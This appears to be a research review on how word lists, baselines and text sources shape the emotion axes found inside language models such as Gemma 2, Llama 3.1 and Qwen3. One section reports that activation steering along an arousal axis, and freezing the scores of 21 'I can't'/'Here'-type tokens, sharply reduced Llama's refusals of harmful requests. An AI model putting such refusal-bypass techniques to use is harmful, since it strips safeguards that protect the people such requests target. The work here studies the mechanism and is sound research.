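All the Gemma 2 results so far come from one list of 171 emotion words. A small example shows how a different list could change the axes even if the model stayed the same. In this example, the first coordinate is valence and the second is arousal, with *excited* at (1, 1), *calm* at (1, −1), *angry* at (−1, 1) and *sad* at (−1, −1). With one word of each kind, both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0. The words vary equally in every direction, so PC1 could be valence, arousal or any line between them.

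Now suppose the list has eight words: three like *excited*, one like *calm*, one like *angry* and three like *sad*. The variances are still 1, but the covariance is

[3(1)(1) + (1)(−1) + (−1)(1) + 3(−1)(−1)] / 8 = 0.5.

The variance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 along the diagonal from *sad* to *excited* and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 along the diagonal from *angry* to *calm*. PC1 therefore follows the *sad*-to-*excited* diagonal, at 45 degrees to both valence and arousal, and explains 1.5/2 = 75% of the variance.

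PC1 now correlates at .87 with both valence and arousal, although the positions of the four kinds of word have not changed. A researcher who checked only valence would conclude that PC1 was a strong valence axis.

### A dispute over the same rotation

Psychologists disagreed for years over a rotation of this kind. Russell described feelings by valence and arousal, but in 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed two other axes for the same plane. Positive Affect runs from enthusiastic and excited to dull and sluggish, and Negative Affect runs from distressed and nervous to calm and relaxed. These axes lie at about 45 degrees to Russell's, much like the two components of the eight-word list.

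Any two perpendicular axes in a plane capture the same total variance, so total variance can't be used to choose between pairs. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, which depends partly on the words chosen. Valence and arousal were almost uncorrelated across Russell's 28 words, so his list gave no reason for rotating the axes by 45 degrees. A list with many words for excitement and sluggishness would tend to make Positive Affect the first principal component. The dispute over the axes was partly about word choice and partly about whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings vary independently.

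How far a list turns the axes also depends on how unequal they are. If two directions have variances s₁² and s₂² and a covariance of c, the components lie at an angle θ to them, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (s₁² − s₂²).

Any nonzero covariance between two components turns their axes by the full 45 degrees if their variances are equal, but only slightly if one variance is much larger. In base Gemma 2 27B, the first three components account for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. If a new word list left these shares unchanged but introduced a covariance equal to 1% of the total variance, the axes would turn by about 4 degrees if the covariance were between PC1 and PC2, and by about 24 degrees if it were between PC2 and PC3. A change of list is therefore more likely to mix arousal (PC2) with whatever PC3 represents than with valence (PC1).

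Hollowell checked whether Gemma's axes were a blend of valence and arousal and found little sign of it. PC1's correlation with arousal is only −.13, and PC2's with valence is −.02. The plane of the two axes also barely turns from one Gemma 2 model to another, by at most 2.2 degrees in nine comparisons. But Hollowell used the same 171 words for every model, so these comparisons don't show how a different list would affect the axes.

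### Twenty-seven emotions and no arousal component

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (April 2026) uses a much shorter list and gets a different result for arousal. Its emotions are the 27 labels of GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit comments that Barenholtz also used. The paper counts 211,225 labelled samples, presumably because several people labelled each of the 58,000 comments, and keeps only those with a single label. For each emotion, it averages the activations at the comments' last tokens and subtracts the average for neutral comments. The models are Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

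The researchers asked each model to rate the 27 labels for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1, and averaged the answers to three versions of the question. In Llama, PC1's correlation with the valence ratings reaches .89 and is above .80 in most of the middle layers. No single component correlates with arousal above .54. Combining several components by regression raised the correlations to .97 for valence and .87 for arousal.

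The regression results measure how well each axis fits the same 27 scores that determined it, so they are less impressive than they look. With 27 points, an ordinary regression on ten unrelated predictors would typically reach a correlation of about .62. The paper penalises large weights, which reduces this overfitting but does not remove it. It also tests the axes on human ratings of 44,728 English words, where valence correlates at .71 but arousal at only .23. Part of that drop may come from switching from whole comments to single words.

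The list itself covers a narrow range of arousal. It contains *relief* and *sadness*, but nothing like *calm*, *serene*, *bored* or *sleepy*. In Llama's ratings, only two of the 27 labels have an arousal below zero, *disappointment* (−0.47) and *sadness* (−0.60), and the average is 0.51. The ratings have a variance of 0.50 for valence and 0.14 for arousal. Even if the model's vectors matched these ratings perfectly, valence would have about three and a half times as much variance as arousal, and any other difference among the emotions could easily move arousal to a later component.

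The paper also reports that the emotions form a circle in the plane of the two fitted axes. Its measure, circularity, is the average distance of the emotions from the centre of the best-fitting circle, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would have an infinite score. The reported scores are 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a solid disc would score about 2.83, because their average distance from the centre is 2/3 of the radius and the standard deviation is 1/√18 of it. Llama's emotions are therefore somewhat ring-like, but Qwen3-14B's score is no higher than that of a solid disc.

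### A lexical explanation of steering

Steering along the fitted arousal axis changes the models' behavior. Raising arousal at a moderate strength cut Llama's refusals on a set of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%. At the highest strength, refusals fell to about 5%, but 29 to 71% of the arousal-steered outputs across the refusal tests were no longer normal text.

The researchers propose that steering changes how often Llama refuses by making some words more likely and others less likely, which they call lexical mediation. The phrase "I can't" appears in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers, which more often begin with words such as "Here" or "Yes". To test this explanation, the researchers chose 21 such tokens and froze their scores at the values they had at the start of each answer. Freezing these tokens without any steering reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%,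 while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect.

They also froze the tokens while steering towards lower arousal, which cut refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%, still 18 points above the 26.0% without steering. However, the frozen scores probably came from the steered model, so steering could already have changed them at the first word. The explanation is therefore plausible but not proven. The average positions of the two sets of tokens also differ more in valence (0.023) than in arousal (0.007), although the arousal axis controlled refusals more consistently.

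If the explanation is right, successful steering is weaker evidence about emotion than it seems, because an axis could control behaviour by making certain words more likely, without the model representing how calm or activated anyone is.

### Refitting Gemma's axes on fewer words

With all 171 emotions and no regression, Hollowell had found that arousal correlated with PC2 at .67. To see whether the number of emotions could explain the difference, Hollowell refitted the components of base Gemma 2 27B on random sets of 27 of the 171. Arousal was no longer on PC2 in two thirds of the sets. Its median correlation with PC2 fell to .43, and the middle half of the sets ranged from .19 to .65. The result depended heavily on which 27 words were drawn, and in about a quarter of the sets the correlation was roughly as high as with the full list.

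The neutral clean-up and the source of the ratings explain the difference between the two studies less well. Arousal correlates with PC2 at .62 without the clean-up, and at .64 with ratings from NRC-VAD, the large collection of human ratings that supplied the 44,728 words. When Hollowell combined several components, the fit to arousal was .89, close to the .87 for Llama. Arousal is therefore recoverable in both studies, which differ mainly on whether it has a component of its own.

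Short lists are unstable partly because unrelated qualities can become correlated by chance. If two qualities are unrelated across emotion words in general, their correlation in a random list of n words typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.20 for 27 words, 0.15 for 45 and 0.08 for 171. If arousal and another quality have nearly the same variance, a correlation of 0.20 between them is enough to rotate the two components far from those qualities.

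Because these random sets match the GoEmotions list only in size, they show that a short list alone can move arousal off PC2, but not how much the shortage of calm words contributed in Llama. The studies also differ in models, texts and choice of tokens. A closer test would refit Gemma's components using only those of the 27 GoEmotions labels that have emotion vectors.

A second refit used only the 45 words that have ratings from Russell and Mehrabian. Hollowell found that arousal then dropped from PC2 to PC3 in all six Gemma 2 models, though it still correlated with PC3 at between .67 and .77 in absolute value. Hollowell had predicted the drop, but had also expected instruction-tuned models to be less affected than base models, and none were.

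PC2 and PC3 have nearly equal variance on this list, so a small change can swap them, and the six-out-of-six result is less decisive than it seems. Hollowell resampled the 45 words 1,000 times, giving all six models the same sample each time. Arousal was on PC2 in 25 to 36% of the samples, depending on the model. All six models had arousal off PC2 in 59% of the samples, and all six had it on PC2 in 22%.

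All six models therefore agreed in 81% of the samples. If each had an independent 30% chance of putting arousal on PC2, all six would do so in less than 0.1% of samples, and none would in about 12%. The order of the two components evidently depends more on the sample of words than on which Gemma model processes the stories, so the six models provide little more evidence on this point than one would.

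### Other ratings and longer lists

Russell and Mehrabian's ratings are nearly fifty years old and come from 300 people who rated 151 emotion terms. Hollowell repeated the refit with the two newer collections from the embedding-table comparison, NRC-VAD and the ratings of 13,915 English words that Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published in 2013. Each row of the table gives the number of models in which arousal falls on PC2 when the components are fitted on the listed words only.

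| Ratings | Words | Models with arousal on PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian | 45 | 0 of 6 |
| NRC-VAD, same words | 45 | 0 of 6 |
| Warriner, same words where available | 42 | 2 of 6 |
| NRC-VAD, all available words | 161 | 5 of 6 |
| Warriner, all available words | 126 | 2 of 6 |

A longer list appears to restore arousal to PC2 in the NRC-VAD rows but not in the Warriner rows. The two longer lists differ in both length and content, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. Resampling again moved arousal between components in every row. These results provide no evidence of a list length above which the arousal axis becomes reliable.

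When the components come from all 171 words, the choice of ratings matters less. In the 27B base model, PC2 is the component that correlates most strongly with arousal under all three collections, at .67 for Russell and Mehrabian, .64 for NRC-VAD and .50 for Warriner. Noise in Warriner's arousal ratings may explain part of its lower correlation. Correcting for their unreliability raises it from .50 to about .60.

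Ratings matter more when researchers use them to build an axis. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, replacing the models' own ratings with NRC-VAD improved the fit for arousal from .87 to .95 in Llama, from .79 to .83 in Qwen3-8B and from .81 to .87 in Qwen3-14B. The paper describes the axes from the two sources as closely aligned. The valence axes had a cosine similarity above .90 at every layer, an angle of less than 26 degrees. For arousal, the paper reports only that the similarity was above .65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees. Two arousal axes that far apart could both fit the 27 labels well and still rank other words differently.

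The choice of words and ratings can also affect conclusions about model size. With Russell and Mehrabian's 45 words, the arousal correlation rises by .17 from the 2B to the 27B base model. Hollowell found a rise of about .15 with NRC-VAD ratings of the same words, but only .06 with 161 words. Most of the drop therefore came from adding words, not from changing the raters. The rise also depends on the layer used, because the arousal correlation jumps at layer 18 of the 2B model. Measured from that layer, the rise is only .01.

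### A surplus of unpleasant words

In base Gemma 2 27B, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative half of the valence axis. This could mean that the model tends to represent emotions as unpleasant, or just that the list contains more unpleasant words than pleasant ones.

Hollowell tested whether the model had a negative slant of its own by using human valence ratings to predict the PC1 positions of the 161 emotions with NRC-VAD ratings. Such a slant should have placed many emotions further towards the negative end than their ratings implied, but the median difference was 0.05 standard deviations in the positive direction, with no significant tendency either way (p = .99). The ratings alone would put 101 of the 161 emotions on the negative side, while Gemma put only 88 there. Hollowell concludes that the surplus on the negative side comes from the word list and not from the model.

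The test would miss a slant that affects all emotions equally, such as the model representing every emotion as slightly more unpleasant than people do. This is because the zero point on PC1 is the average of the list, not an absolute neutral point, and an ordinary regression absorbs any uniform shift. The test does rule out the simplest reading of the count of 93, since the human ratings predict at least as large a surplus.

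An unbalanced list can also affect the lengths of the vectors. Hollowell found that emotions nearer the pleasant end of PC1 tend to have longer vectors (r = .41), and that the shortest belong to words for general distress, such as *troubled* and *upset*. Subtracting the mean may explain part of this. Suppose 93 unpleasant emotions sat at −1 on an axis and 78 pleasant ones at +1. Their mean would be about −0.09, so after subtraction the pleasant emotions would be about 1.09 from zero and the unpleasant ones about 0.91. The pleasant vectors would be about a fifth longer along that axis because there were fewer of them.

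One remedy is to give each kind of emotion equal weight. In the eight-word example, averaging the three *excited*-type words into one point and the three *sad*-type words into another would restore the original square, and the 45-degree axis would disappear. With 171 words, however, the researcher would first have to decide which words belong together. Gemma's families change noticeably from one run of k-means to the next, so this would replace the choice of words with a choice of groupings. Reporting the axes under several reasonable weightings would at least show whether the choice matters.

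### When the baseline changes the similarity

Changing the subtracted mean can alter cosine similarities without changing the components. On the four-word map, *excited* and *calm* are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. If *angry* and *sad* were removed from the list, the mean of the remaining two words would be (1, 0). Subtracting it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1, so *excited* and *calm* would appear opposite instead of unrelated.

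Principal component analysis centres the vectors, so the same activations give the same components whether the researcher first subtracts a neutral-comment baseline or the mean over all emotions. Pairwise similarities change with the baseline, so a claim that two states are distinct depends on which baseline the researcher used.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main set has 200 short sentences that end with "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls, divided equally among fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral statements. To get the pain direction, they subtracted the mean activation for all the controls from the mean for the pain sentences, then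 cleaned up the result using the controls.

The researchers built the fear direction by subtracting neutral sentences, but the controls they subtracted from pain included the fear sentences. The cosine between the pain and fear directions averaged only .12, which alone suggests that the models represent pain and fear as nearly unrelated. When the researchers built both directions against neutral sentences, the cosine rose to .58. The cosine between pain and negative emotion rose from .21 to .77.

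A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that, relative to neutral text, pain consists of one unit of general distress and one unit of a quality unique to pain. Fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world each have one unit of distress and one unit of their own unique quality, while painless sensations have only a unit of their own unique quality. All these qualities are at right angles to one another. Pain and fear each have length √2 and share only the unit of distress, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2), or .50.

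The average of the five controls contains 0.6 units of distress and 0.2 units of the fear-specific part. Subtracting it from pain leaves 0.4 units of distress and −0.2 units of the fear-specific part. The dot product with fear falls from 1 to 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2), and the cosine falls to .12. Pain and fear have as much in common as before, but the subtraction has removed most of the distress they share from the pain vector.

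Barenholtz ran the same comparisons on static word vectors of the sentences. The table shows the results alongside those for the language models and the simple model.

| Baselines | Simple model | Language models | GloVe | Word2Vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for pain, neutral for fear | .12 | .12 | .05 | .03 | −.01 |
| Neutral for both | .50 | .58 | .61 | .54 | .61 |
| Controls for both | .11 | .08 | .11 | .13 | .03 |

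Static vectors reproduce both the large overlap against neutral text and the small one against the controls, so neither result requires a model to process the sentences in context. The two comparisons also measure different things, since pain and fear have much in common compared with a neutral statement but less compared with other unpleasant things.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that the pain direction in Llama-3.1-8B was more similar to joy (.24) than to anger (.16), and unrelated to calm (.00). This ordering is less surprising if the pain direction comes from a contrast with controls that include anger, as in the original study. Such a contrast removes some of what pain and anger share, but leaves whatever pain shares with joy, such as intensity, because joy was not among the controls.

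Some comparisons give the same result under every baseline. Tagliabue and colleagues also built a pain direction from a second set of sentences with a more rigid template. Its cosine with the main pain direction was .60 with the original method, .92 against neutral sentences and .80 against the controls. In each case, the main pain direction was closer to this second one than to fear or negative emotion. With static word vectors and the original method, the cosine between the two pain directions was only .14 to .30, so the agreement between the two sets of sentences depends on something that averaged word vectors mostly lack.

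## Bare words, generated stories and human-written text

The study of 27 GoEmotions labels and the Gemma 2 replications differ in both their word lists and their input texts. The GoEmotions study used Reddit comments, while the replications used stories written by Claude. Studies rarely differ in text format alone, so the effect of format on the axes is hard to isolate.

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) derived their axes from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) gave models Reddit comments and asked them to choose an emotion label for each. The nearest equivalent for single words is Kozlowski and colleagues' work on Gemma 3's embedding table.

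| What the model reads | Study | Emotions | Main axes | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | Kozlowski and colleagues | 301 words, mostly not emotions | Evaluation, potency, activity | No layers run; researchers chose the scales |
| Generated stories | Hollowell | 171 words | Valence, then arousal | 1,200 stories per emotion |
| Rewritten sentences | Reichman and colleagues | 9 labels, including neutral | Valence, dominance, approach, then arousal | Axes named from the order of the emotions |
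| Classification prompts | Choi and Weber | 20 or 16 labels | V-shaped map of valence and arousal | Only correctly classified comments |
| Human-written comments | *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* | 27 labels | Valence, but no single arousal component | Last token only; neutral baseline |

Valence, or the closely related dimension of evaluation, appears in every row. Arousal is clearly the second component only for generated stories, but that study also has by far the longest list of emotions and a lot of text for each. Studies that change the text while keeping the model and emotions the same provide stronger evidence.

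### Changing the writer but not the reader

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* tests two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, on stories the models wrote themselves. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions and was not allowed to name the emotion. Each model then read both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlations at any layer between PC1 and human ratings of valence, and between PC2 and human ratings of arousal.

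| Model reading | Valence, Apertus stories | Valence, Gemma stories | Arousal, Apertus stories | Arousal, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | .72 | .76 | .17 | .45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | .79 | .83 | .21 | .41 |

Changing which model writes the stories moves the arousal correlation by .20 to .28, while changing which model reads them moves it by only .04. Both models do better with Gemma's stories, so the advantage does not come from a model reading its own prose. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more than Apertus's in the intensity and physical signs of emotion, but they did not analyse the stories to check.

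The weaker result may not show an arousal axis. With about 170 words, a correlation of .17 is barely distinguishable from zero, and it is the highest across 31 layers. However, the study looked for arousal only on PC2, so it would have missed an arousal axis if Apertus's stories had moved it to PC3, much as shorter word lists did in Gemma 2. Nine stories per emotion also leave more noise than Hollowell's 1,200, and noise would hide a weak axis before a strong one.

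Models also differ in how reliably they avoid naming emotions when told not to. Barenholtz had to discard 493 of the 1,300 texts generated by Qwen2.5-7B, almost all because they named an emotion. Hollowell found no named emotions in 300 of Claude's stories. Two sets of stories written from the same prompt can therefore contain very different amounts of emotional vocabulary unless someone screens them.

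Stories from a third model gave a different second axis. *Gemotions*, a replication posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, extracted vectors from Gemma 4 31B using 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Two-thirds of the way through the network, PC1 was again valence and explained 36.9% of the variance. PC2 explained 11.7% and ran from *stubborn*, *vindictive* and *spiteful* to *serene*, *peaceful* and *nostalgic*, which *Gemotions* describes as hostile against tranquil rather than as arousal.

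That label is based on the words at the two ends, not on a correlation with ratings. The calm end closely resembles the one in Claude and Gemma 2, where *serene* and *nostalgic* also appear. The other end differs, since *playful* was among the most activated emotions in both of those models. The difference could come from Gemini's style or from the model, which is newer and ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

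### Stories against pictures

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of source and model more broadly in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They used Ekman's six emotions and three models that process both text and images. The stimuli were three sets of stories from different language models and four sets of images: two of real faces, one of synthetic portraits and one of synthetic scenes.

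The median match between sets of pairwise similarities was .95 when different models processed the same source and .66 when one model processed different sources. Valence matched human ratings fairly consistently, while the match for arousal varied from source to source, among both the stories and the images.

The .66 overstates the effect of changing the story writer, because 12 of the 21 pairs among the seven sources compare stories with images. RAF-DB, a collection of faces, also accounts for much of the largest change, because disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger in it than in most other sources. Six emotions give only 15 pairwise similarities, so moving one emotion can change the match considerably.

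The small number of emotions also matters for the axes. Six vectors with their mean removed span at most five dimensions, so two components would explain 40% of the variance even if the emotions were all equally far apart. Xing and colleagues found that two components explained 55 to 75%. With six points, a correlation with human ratings must also exceed .81 to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

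Images are a useful test of the lexical account because a photograph of a face contains no words. Story-based and image-based vectors for the same emotion pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of .15 to .31. Yet adding a story-based vector while a model processed a photograph of a face shifted its interpretation towards that emotion about as well as adding an image-based vector did.

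Words in the stimulus can't explain a geometry that comes from images of faces. But these models learned to connect images with language, so a scowl might call up the same associations as the word *angry*. The image vectors do raise the scores of words for their own emotions.

### Reading a passage or writing one

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) studied twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. Jeong gave the models short third-person passages about 21 states, such as *afraid*, *brooding*, *proud* and *neutral*, then took the activation at each passage's last token and subtracted the mean over all 21 states.

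To compare two models, Jeong ranked the 210 pairwise similarities in each and correlated the ranks. The correlations ranged from .74 to .92 among the instruction-tuned models from five families. The model from the sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, matched them less well. Its activations were almost parallel even for unrelated neutral sentences, which makes its similarities unreliable.

All the models read the same passages, so some of this agreement may come from the wording. The paper mentions several passages per emotion in one place but a total of 21 passages in another. If each emotion had only one passage, that passage's topic and particular words could strongly affect the vector.

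Jeong then compared these vectors with ones taken while a model *generated* a story about each emotion. This part of the study covers only Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each comparison uses vectors from the same model.

| Comparison | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages and generating stories | .091 | .355 |
| Two ways of generating stories | .019 | .033 |
| Generating stories with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers | .215 | .527 |
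| Reading at 16-bit and generating at 8-bit | .409 | .325 |

The figures of .019 and .033 are the ones that Hollowell cites as evidence that implementation choices can reduce agreement between studies to about .02 or .03. They do not compare two models, or reading with generation. They compare two ways of extracting vectors from generated stories in the same model, with eight settings changed at once:

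- five story prompts or one
- ten samples or one
- always choosing the likeliest next token, or sampling at random
- a limit of 256 tokens or 100
- the activation halfway through the story or at its last token
- the middle layer or the layer that best separates the emotions
- chat formatting or none
- subtracting a neutral baseline or the mean over all emotions

The paper describes one of the two set-ups inconsistently. The text defines this set-up as an earlier 8-bit pipeline, while a figure caption describes it as 16-bit. Only the caption fits the results, because the paper treats that earlier 8-bit pipeline as the one in its precision test, which gave .215 and .527.

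Jeong did not vary the eight settings separately, so the result cannot show which of them matters. Some could have a large effect on their own, as the choice of baseline did for the similarity of pain and fear.

The number of samples may matter even more. A vector based on one randomly sampled story reflects that story's plot as well as its emotion, so Jeong might get different results by running the same set-up again. If two measurements have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, random error limits their expected correlation to √(r₁r₂). With reliabilities of .05 and .80, for instance, the limit would be .20 even if the underlying geometries were identical. The other set-up may not be very reliable either, because it generates ten stories from each prompt by always choosing the most likely token, which should produce the same story ten times.

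The contrast between reading and generation is also confounded, because it changes the text, token position, layer, chat formatting and baseline as well as the task. For Mistral, changing both the task and the precision left more agreement (.409) than changing either alone (.091 and .215), so these comparisons do not separate into independent effects.

Numerical precision may seem to matter so much because the model is writing the stories. A tiny numerical difference can change one word, which then changes the rest of the story. When Hollowell gave Gemma 2 the same stories at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, the vectors were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least .9998. An 8-bit format is much coarser, so the two tests are not equivalent, but a fair test of precision would use the same text at each precision.

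### Asking the model to name the emotion

Choi and Weber prompted Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify a Reddit comment by choosing from a shuffled list of GoEmotions labels. They averaged the activations over the whole prompt and kept only the comments the model had classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. Requiring at least 100 correctly classified comments per emotion left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

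Every prompt contains the emotion labels, so their presence cannot separate one emotion from another. Using only the comments that the model labelled correctly is a more serious problem. This probably favours comments with obvious verbal markers, such as *thanks* for gratitude. It also means that the model answered "joy" for every comment in the *joy* group, so the activations may partly reflect the word the model was about to produce.

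For each pair of emotions, Choi and Weber trained a classifier on the activations and used its accuracy on test comments as the distance between them. They mapped these distances in two dimensions. The emotions formed a V, with *neutral* at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other, so arousal was higher for more strongly pleasant or unpleasant emotions. The layout resembled a map of human word ratings more than chance would predict in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

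This test fits both axes together, so a strong match on valence could produce a significant result even if arousal contributed little. The V also resembles the U shape that Westbury and colleagues found in ordinary vocabulary, and the GoEmotions labels include few calm states that could fill the space between the arms. In Gemma 2 27B, using 171 emotions and Claude's stories, the corresponding relationship was weak, with a correlation of only .24 between the strength of an emotion's valence and its position on PC2.

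The flat map also leaves out most of the variation. Choi and Weber measured how evenly the variance spreads over dimensions with the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²,

where λ_k is the variance along dimension k. For 20 emotions the ratio can be at most 19, when all of them are equally far apart. Gemma's was about 17, which means that two dimensions can hold no more than about a fifth of the variance. Its classifiers separated nearly every pair with high accuracy, so the distances hardly differed. Choi and Weber found the same broad layout when they used cosine distance instead, which suggests that the V is real but a minor part of what distinguishes these emotions.

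### From synthetic sentences to human writing

Reichman and colleagues asked more directly whether human writing reproduces the positions found with synthetic text. They derived emotion directions from the rewritten sentences and compared them with eight human-written collections in English and five other languages. The collections included tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They used versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral.

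The average activation for an emotion in human-written text had a cosine similarity of .83 to .94 with the average for the same emotion in synthetic text. The similarity was only slightly higher for English than for the other languages. Linear probes restricted to the synthetic emotion space identified the emotion of human-written texts 39 to 47% of the time, which was above chance.

A cosine of .9 is less impressive if all the texts have a lot in common. Jeong found an average similarity of .64 among twenty unrelated neutral sentences in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the averages that Reichman and colleagues compared retain a component shared by all texts, synthetic anger might also look similar to human-written joy. The similarity between mismatched emotions would therefore be a useful baseline.

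Distances carried over less well than directions. Stress, which divides the squared errors in the distances by the squared distances, was .15 for the base version of Llama in English, a typical error of about 39% (√.15), and .59 for the base version of OLMo 2. About half of the layers in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 were severely distorted on a related measure. Reichman and colleagues therefore claim that the directions are preserved but the exact geometry is not.

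The stress figures measure how much the space is warped. They do not directly test the circumplex, such as whether anger stays closer to disgust than to joy, because the distances appear to be between texts with the same emotion label.

The axes from the synthetic sentences are also tentative. Reichman and colleagues named them from the order of nine emotion labels along each axis, calling PC1 valence, PC2 dominance, PC3 approach or avoidance, and PC4 possibly arousal. Fear and sadness lie opposite happiness and surprise on PC2, so that axis could be read as valence almost as easily as dominance. With so few labels, the late appearance of arousal may be due as much to the choice of labels as to the sentences.

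A follow-up, *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions about human-written passages with different emotional tones. Without extra training, the model answered 48% of questions correctly for neutral passages, 36% for happy ones and 31% for angry ones. A classifier could also identify a passage's emotion 86% of the time from the model's attention pattern, meaning how strongly each token draws on the others. Emotion in human-written text therefore correlates with measurable differences in processing, but the happy and angry passages are different texts, and their content or difficulty may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

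### Gemma's vectors on ordinary documents

Hollowell tested vectors from Claude's stories on 47,274 documents from public collections, totaling 25.1 million tokens. For each of the 171 emotions, he took the 20 documents with the strongest activation, which gave 723 different documents because many emotions shared some. He then correlated the activations of every pair of vectors across the tokens of these documents. The resulting correlations matched the vectors' cosine similarities at .907.

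Part of this agreement is mathematically built in. The score of a token with activation x on a vector v_e is v_e · x, so for two vectors of length 1, the correlation between their scores over many tokens is

v_eᵀ S v_g / √(v_eᵀ S v_e × v_gᵀ S v_g),

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the activations varied equally in every direction, this would be exactly the cosine similarity of the two vectors, whatever the text was about. Near-synonyms such as *afraid* and *scared* would rise and fall together on almost any document.

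The .907 match therefore shows that ordinary text does not greatly distort the geometry, but it is weak evidence that people's writing arranges emotions in the same way. Removing each document's average lowered the match only to .895, so differences in topic between documents do not explain the match. Running the same comparison on emotionally neutral documents would show how much of the match requires emotional text.

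Each vector may also have its own baseline level of activation. In *Gemotions*, the same five emotions had the highest average scores, in the same order, for a general text collection and for chatbot conversations: *reflective*, *lonely*, *desperate*, *grief-stricken* and *heartbroken*. Two such different sources are unlikely to have such similar emotional content.

Hollowell met a similar problem when he gave Gemma 2 the 12 messages that Sofroniew and colleagues had written to evoke particular emotions. The emotion with the highest raw score was wrong for every message. After he subtracted each vector's average score over the messages, the right emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all 12. He introduced this correction after the first test failed, and does not count the result as a finding.

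### Where the activation peaks

Hollowell also checked which token activated each vector most strongly. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), it was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, a space or a function word such as *the*. Most of these tokens have no emotional meaning of their own. But 66.0% of 200 random directions also peaked on such tokens, against 51.5% of the emotion vectors in the same comparison. Much of this pattern therefore comes from how extreme activations behave in general.

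The numerals came from placeholders such as NAME_1, which had replaced people's names in chatbot conversations. The peak fell on one of these digits in 36 cases. The surrounding passage was often emotional, as in a sentence about the named person being overjoyed. Hollowell cites an earlier finding by Tigges and colleagues that language models partly summarise sentiment at names and punctuation. The peak at the digit may be an artefact of the placeholder, or the model may be gathering information there from the preceding words.

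Among the 148 top documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector peaked on that word in only nine (6.1%). A vector that simply detected its emotion word should peak there whenever the word appears, so this is strong evidence against the simplest lexical account. The rate is still higher than chance. The documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a word that appears once would match a randomly chosen token less than 0.1% of the time.

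A vector that responds to the surrounding vocabulary could also produce this result. A model's activation at any token can carry information from all earlier tokens, so *pounding*, *breath* and *trembling* could together produce a peak at the full stop that follows them. The peak's location therefore doesn't show which words caused it.

The fear vectors give some reason to suspect such an influence. Hollowell examined the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related emotions, 320 in all, and found only 72 different peaks. *Frightened* and *scared* shared 19 of their 20 passages, as did *on edge* and *unnerved*. He describes the family as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector" at these extremes. Racing hearts also appear in Claude's stories about fear, so the vectors may encode the phrase along with the emotion. Deleting the phrase from the strongest passages but keeping the danger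 would show how much of the activation depends on it.

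## Vignettes that never name the emotion

The racing hearts in Gemma's top fear passages show how closely an emotion can be tied to a stock phrase. Keyword-free vignettes avoid such phrases by conveying the emotion through events alone. Psychologists can specify what those events must convey.

### Describing a situation by its appraisals

According to appraisal theories, emotions arise from appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, such as who caused it or whether anyone can control it. Suppose Sam's dog has died. Sam's emotion will probably depend on the cause: guilt if the dog escaped through a gate Sam left open, anger if a neighbour poisoned it, and sadness if it died of old age. A description such as "very unpleasant, caused by me, impossible to undo" therefore suggests guilt without naming the emotion or the event.

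Lists of appraisals vary in length. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth used six in 1985, and *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) uses 24. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2023) uses 21 for crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 short English descriptions of events. Each writer recalled an event that had made them feel a given emotion, completed a sentence such as "I felt anger when...", and rated the event on every appraisal from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for four emotions.

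| Emotion | Unpleasant | Caused by the writer | Caused by someone else | Caused by chance or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
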